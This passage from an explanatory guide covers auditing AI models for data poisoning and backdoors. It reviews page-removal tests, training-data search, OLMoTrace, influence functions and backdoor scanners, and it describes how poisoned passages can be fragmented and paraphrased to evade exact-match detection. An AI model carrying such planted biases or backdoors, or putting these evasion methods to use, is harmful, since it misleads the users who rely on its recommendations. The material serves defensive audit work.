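(b − c)² / (b + c) = (22 − 2)² / (22 + 2) = 400/24 ≈ 16.7

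If the page had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 16.7 less than once in 20,000 tests. The page therefore almost certainly changed the model's recommendations in this setting. The size of the change is less certain, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 15 points.

A larger statistic doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect. When Luo and Chen moved user-generated pages to the bottom of the list, 219 of 1,350 answers changed from fooled to not fooled and 106 changed the other way. That shift of 8.4 percentage points is smaller than the one for the boots, but the statistic, about 39, is more than twice as large because Luo and Chen compared more pairs.

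Removing one suspect page may not reveal its influence if other pages make the same claim. For example, removing any one of three copied reviews may change nothing, while removing all three might change a great deal. The auditor should therefore remove suspect pages both one at a time and as a group. Blocking a list of known sites may not be enough either. In GDI's small test with Kremlin-linked sites, blocking nearly eliminated the sites from the search results but hardly changed the answers.

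Counting citations can't replace these methods, because a citation doesn't show that the page caused the answer. A model may cite a page for something it would have written anyway, or use a page without citing it. Alyukov and colleagues also note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers.

Even a clear result from page removal doesn't prove meme poisoning, because a page with honest test results could produce the same 10-point shift. The auditor still has to judge whether the evidence warrants the recommendation, here by finding out whether the boots are any good. The result also applies only to the saved pages and the model as the auditor ran it. A commercial assistant may send the model short extracts or run further searches, and only the developer's logs can show exactly what the model received.

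### Searching the training data

If the shift remains when search is turned off, the next place to look is the training data. The University of Washington's *Allen School researchers earn EMNLP Best Paper Award* (2026) estimates that storing a searchable index of internet-sized text by earlier methods would cost about $500,000 a month. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this much cheaper with a compressed index that still finds exact phrases.

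Exact search works well for a slogan or an invented name but misses a retold joke. Comparing five-word sequences, as in the study of Chinese state media, can also find partly rewritten passages. Neither method can show that a commercial model trained on a page found in a public archive, because developers filter these archives before training. For example, thousands of archived pages from the Russian site left no trace in Meta's model.

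Text completion, the method that recovered the RT article, tests the model by having it continue a distinctive passage. This test needs controls too, such as passages of similar length and style written after the model's training data ends. If the model completes some of those, the passages are too easy to guess.

Testing whether a model can complete passages from suspect sources can work on chat models, since Waight and colleagues got several commercial ones to complete passages from state media. DFRLab, which used a pretrained model, argues that the method can't work on chat models because their later training hides what they memorised. A failure does mean less with a chat model, which may decline to continue the text.

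A model's ability to complete a passage doesn't fully prove that the passage was in its training data. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Ken Liu, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers found passages that a model could complete, deleted exact copies of them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the passages. When the researchers also removed every document that shared even a short sequence of words with the passages, this fell to about 1%.

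Many of the surviving completions result from near-copies in the training data, and others from ordinary prediction. A model given "Part I, Part II, Part III" can continue with "Part IV" without having trained on a document that contains that sequence. Completing a long, unusual passage is therefore strong evidence that a model learned that text or something very close to it, but not that it learned the text from a particular website.

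Failure to complete a passage is weaker evidence, because a model can absorb a claim from a thousand paraphrases without memorising any of them. Someone could also exploit this. Liu and his co-authors broke a passage into fragments, replaced some of its words and changed its capital letters, so that the training examples shared no sequence of words with the original. After a little fine-tuning on these examples, the model could reproduce the original exactly.

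### Tracing an answer to its sources

Some tools start from a model's answer and search for the training documents behind it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Olmo models from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that publishes their full training data. It uses infini-gram, a search engine that sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. Halving the list about 42 times is enough to find the right place in a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens.

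The tool handles each answer in five steps:

1. Find the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the ones that are long and contain unusual words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each.
4. Merge passages that overlap, and merge extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well they match the question and the whole answer.

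This took an average of 4.5 seconds in a test on 98 conversations. Ai2 says the tool also works with Olmo 3, released in November 2025. An AI judge rated the top document's relevance at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the best match is often only moderately relevant.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model's output. The phrase "waterproof and comfortable" may appear in thousands of documents, and a model could have produced it without any of them. The tool can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on programs after changing names in the code. On longer snippets, the tool scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke up a matching passage. Paraphrasing a forum post should cause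 the same problem.

Influence functions don't need matching words. They estimate how much a model's prediction would change if its developer retrained it without one document:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In this formula, z is the training document and z′ is the answer. L measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇L is the direction of parameter change that increases L fastest. H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. A document gets a high score if learning from it would make the answer more probable. Researchers cannot compute H⁻¹ exactly for a large model, so they approximate it.

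Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether these scores find the right documents. They trained one small model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences relevant to certain facts. They kept only the facts that the first model got right and the second didn't, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Even with the best method, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and only 26% did for a model trained on Wikipedia. For grammar, the best method's results ranged from 30% to 86%.

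Many of the other sentences were related to the fact but didn't state it. With one method on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Warsaw without Poland. For the boots, such a tool might return pages about the brand and pages about wet trails, but only a few that recommend the brand for wet trails. These results are useful for finding leads but are poor evidence against a particular page.

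The same experiment shows that deleting the source of a claim may not remove the claim from a model. The full Wikipedia model knew roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported. The model trained without the relevant sentences failed on 261 of these but still got about 400 right. It may have learned them from indirect clues or from sentences that the filter missed. These models were all small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and nobody knows how well the results carry over to commercial models. Influence scores can also be misleading. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed the data.

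Averaging influence scores over groups of documents makes them less noisy. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study in which Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty scored 5.68 million of the roughly 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's training data and averaged the scores by topic and format. Literature and other writing about people mattered most for questions about social situations. The researchers then ran the right kind of check, which is to change the model and measure the effect. When they made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, it did worse on those questions than when it unlearned random literary documents.

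A small campaign would be hard to find this way. The sample covers about 0.45% of the corpus, so it would contain, on average, about one of 250 planted documents. The method is better suited to testing whether a large category, such as product reviews or state news, influences a model.

Tracing is easier in fine-tuning data, which is much smaller. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which starts from insecure code written by a model. It summarises the flaw, narrows the training files to 500 candidates, and has a language model check each one. Among more than a million files, it missed fewer than 3% of the planted ones and cost about a third of a dollar per case. Removing the files it found reduced the attack's success almost to zero. The method needs the developer's training files, and it would probably be harder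 to apply to an opinion about boots, which has no flaw as definite as a disabled security check.

The most convincing test would be to retrain the model without the suspect documents. Only the developer can do that, and for a large model it would cost far more than most investigations could justify. Training a smaller model with and without those documents is cheaper, but the brand-preference experiments show that effects can change with model size and later training.

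### Scanning for backdoors

A backdoor has no effect without its trigger, so an audit with ordinary questions will find nothing unusual. Scanners instead check the model itself for signs of a backdoor. They are less useful for ordinary meme poisoning, which usually has no trigger, but an investigator may want to rule a backdoor out.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner based on three patterns. Models with a backdoor tend to leak the training examples that planted it when given the special markers that normally begin a conversation. Their attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a prompt affects the output, concentrates on the trigger. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase. It collects leaked text, cuts it into possible triggers and ranks them.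 It needs the model's weights but no knowledge of what the backdoor does.

The results are good for simple backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models (88%) backdoored to give a fixed response to the trigger. When the response was insecure code that varied from case to case, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the same calculation as for the audit with no hits, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. A rate that high would be a serious problem for anyone scanning thousands of models. The models had at most 14 billion parameters.

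The scanner also depends on the model leaking the right text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated passages had anything to do with it. This suggests that a trigger based on a subject or tone is much harder to find than a fixed phrase, although the test didn't cover the full scanner.

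BAIT, another scanner, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the first token of that response, adding each one to a set of unrelated prompts. If the model continues with the same sentence whatever the prompt, that sentence is probably the planted response. Some versions don't need the model's weights, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes testing BAIT on three closed OpenAI models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. The method relies on a fixed response, so it isn't suited to a backdoor that makes a model praise a brand in different words each time.

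In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to compare detection methods. The best simple method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Three other, more sophisticated methods, which adjust a prompt step by step to produce the behaviour, never found the trigger.

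In those 14 successes, the team had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, so the test measures how well the method recognises a trigger, not how well it finds one. A defender could try every token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase. High scores can also be misleading. In one model the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also produced the bad behaviour, so its rank was not evidence that it had been planted.

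In the benchmark's closest case to a biased opinion, Hughes and colleagues used no trigger word. They trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, which worked in 55% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. A search for unusual tokens can't find this bias. A tester could probably find it by asking neutral questions about Musk and a few comparable people, but would first have to know whom to ask about.

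### Looking for coordination

None of these tests shows whether anyone organised the content. That needs separate evidence, because a single joke may affect a system much more than a coordinated campaign, which may have no effect.

Timing is the easiest sign to check. Eleven articles promoting the Apollo-9 wristband appeared over three days, which would be suspicious for an obscure product. But a real product launch or a news agency story that many newspapers print can cause the same burst. The auditor should compare the pattern with earlier launches of similar products. Dates printed on a page can be false, so it helps to look up the page in a web archive. The first capture shows the page existed by then, though it may be much older.

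Copied wording is stronger evidence, especially when the copies share a mistake or an invented detail. It shows that the pages have a common source, though they may have different owners. The news site that repeated the rabies hoax had apparently taken it from Reddit without being involved in the hoax. Even if nobody coordinated the copies, tracing them to the earliest version lets the auditor count them as one source.

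Shared infrastructure is better evidence of common control. Sites may use the same server, page template, advertising account or contact details. DFRLab found that many sites in the Chinese Glassbridge network loaded their articles in the same unusual way. Sharing a popular template or a large hosting company proves little because thousands of unrelated sites do the same. The auditor should look for several rare features together. On a forum, usually only the platform can check whether accounts share a device or a payment method, so moderators and outside researchers mostly have to judge from the posts.

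Coordination can be innocent. Members of a fan club may post on the same day, copy each other's wording and share a website, all because they love the singer. A search for coordination can also miss a hoax. The hot-dog hoax began with one page by one author, so an early search would have found nothing.
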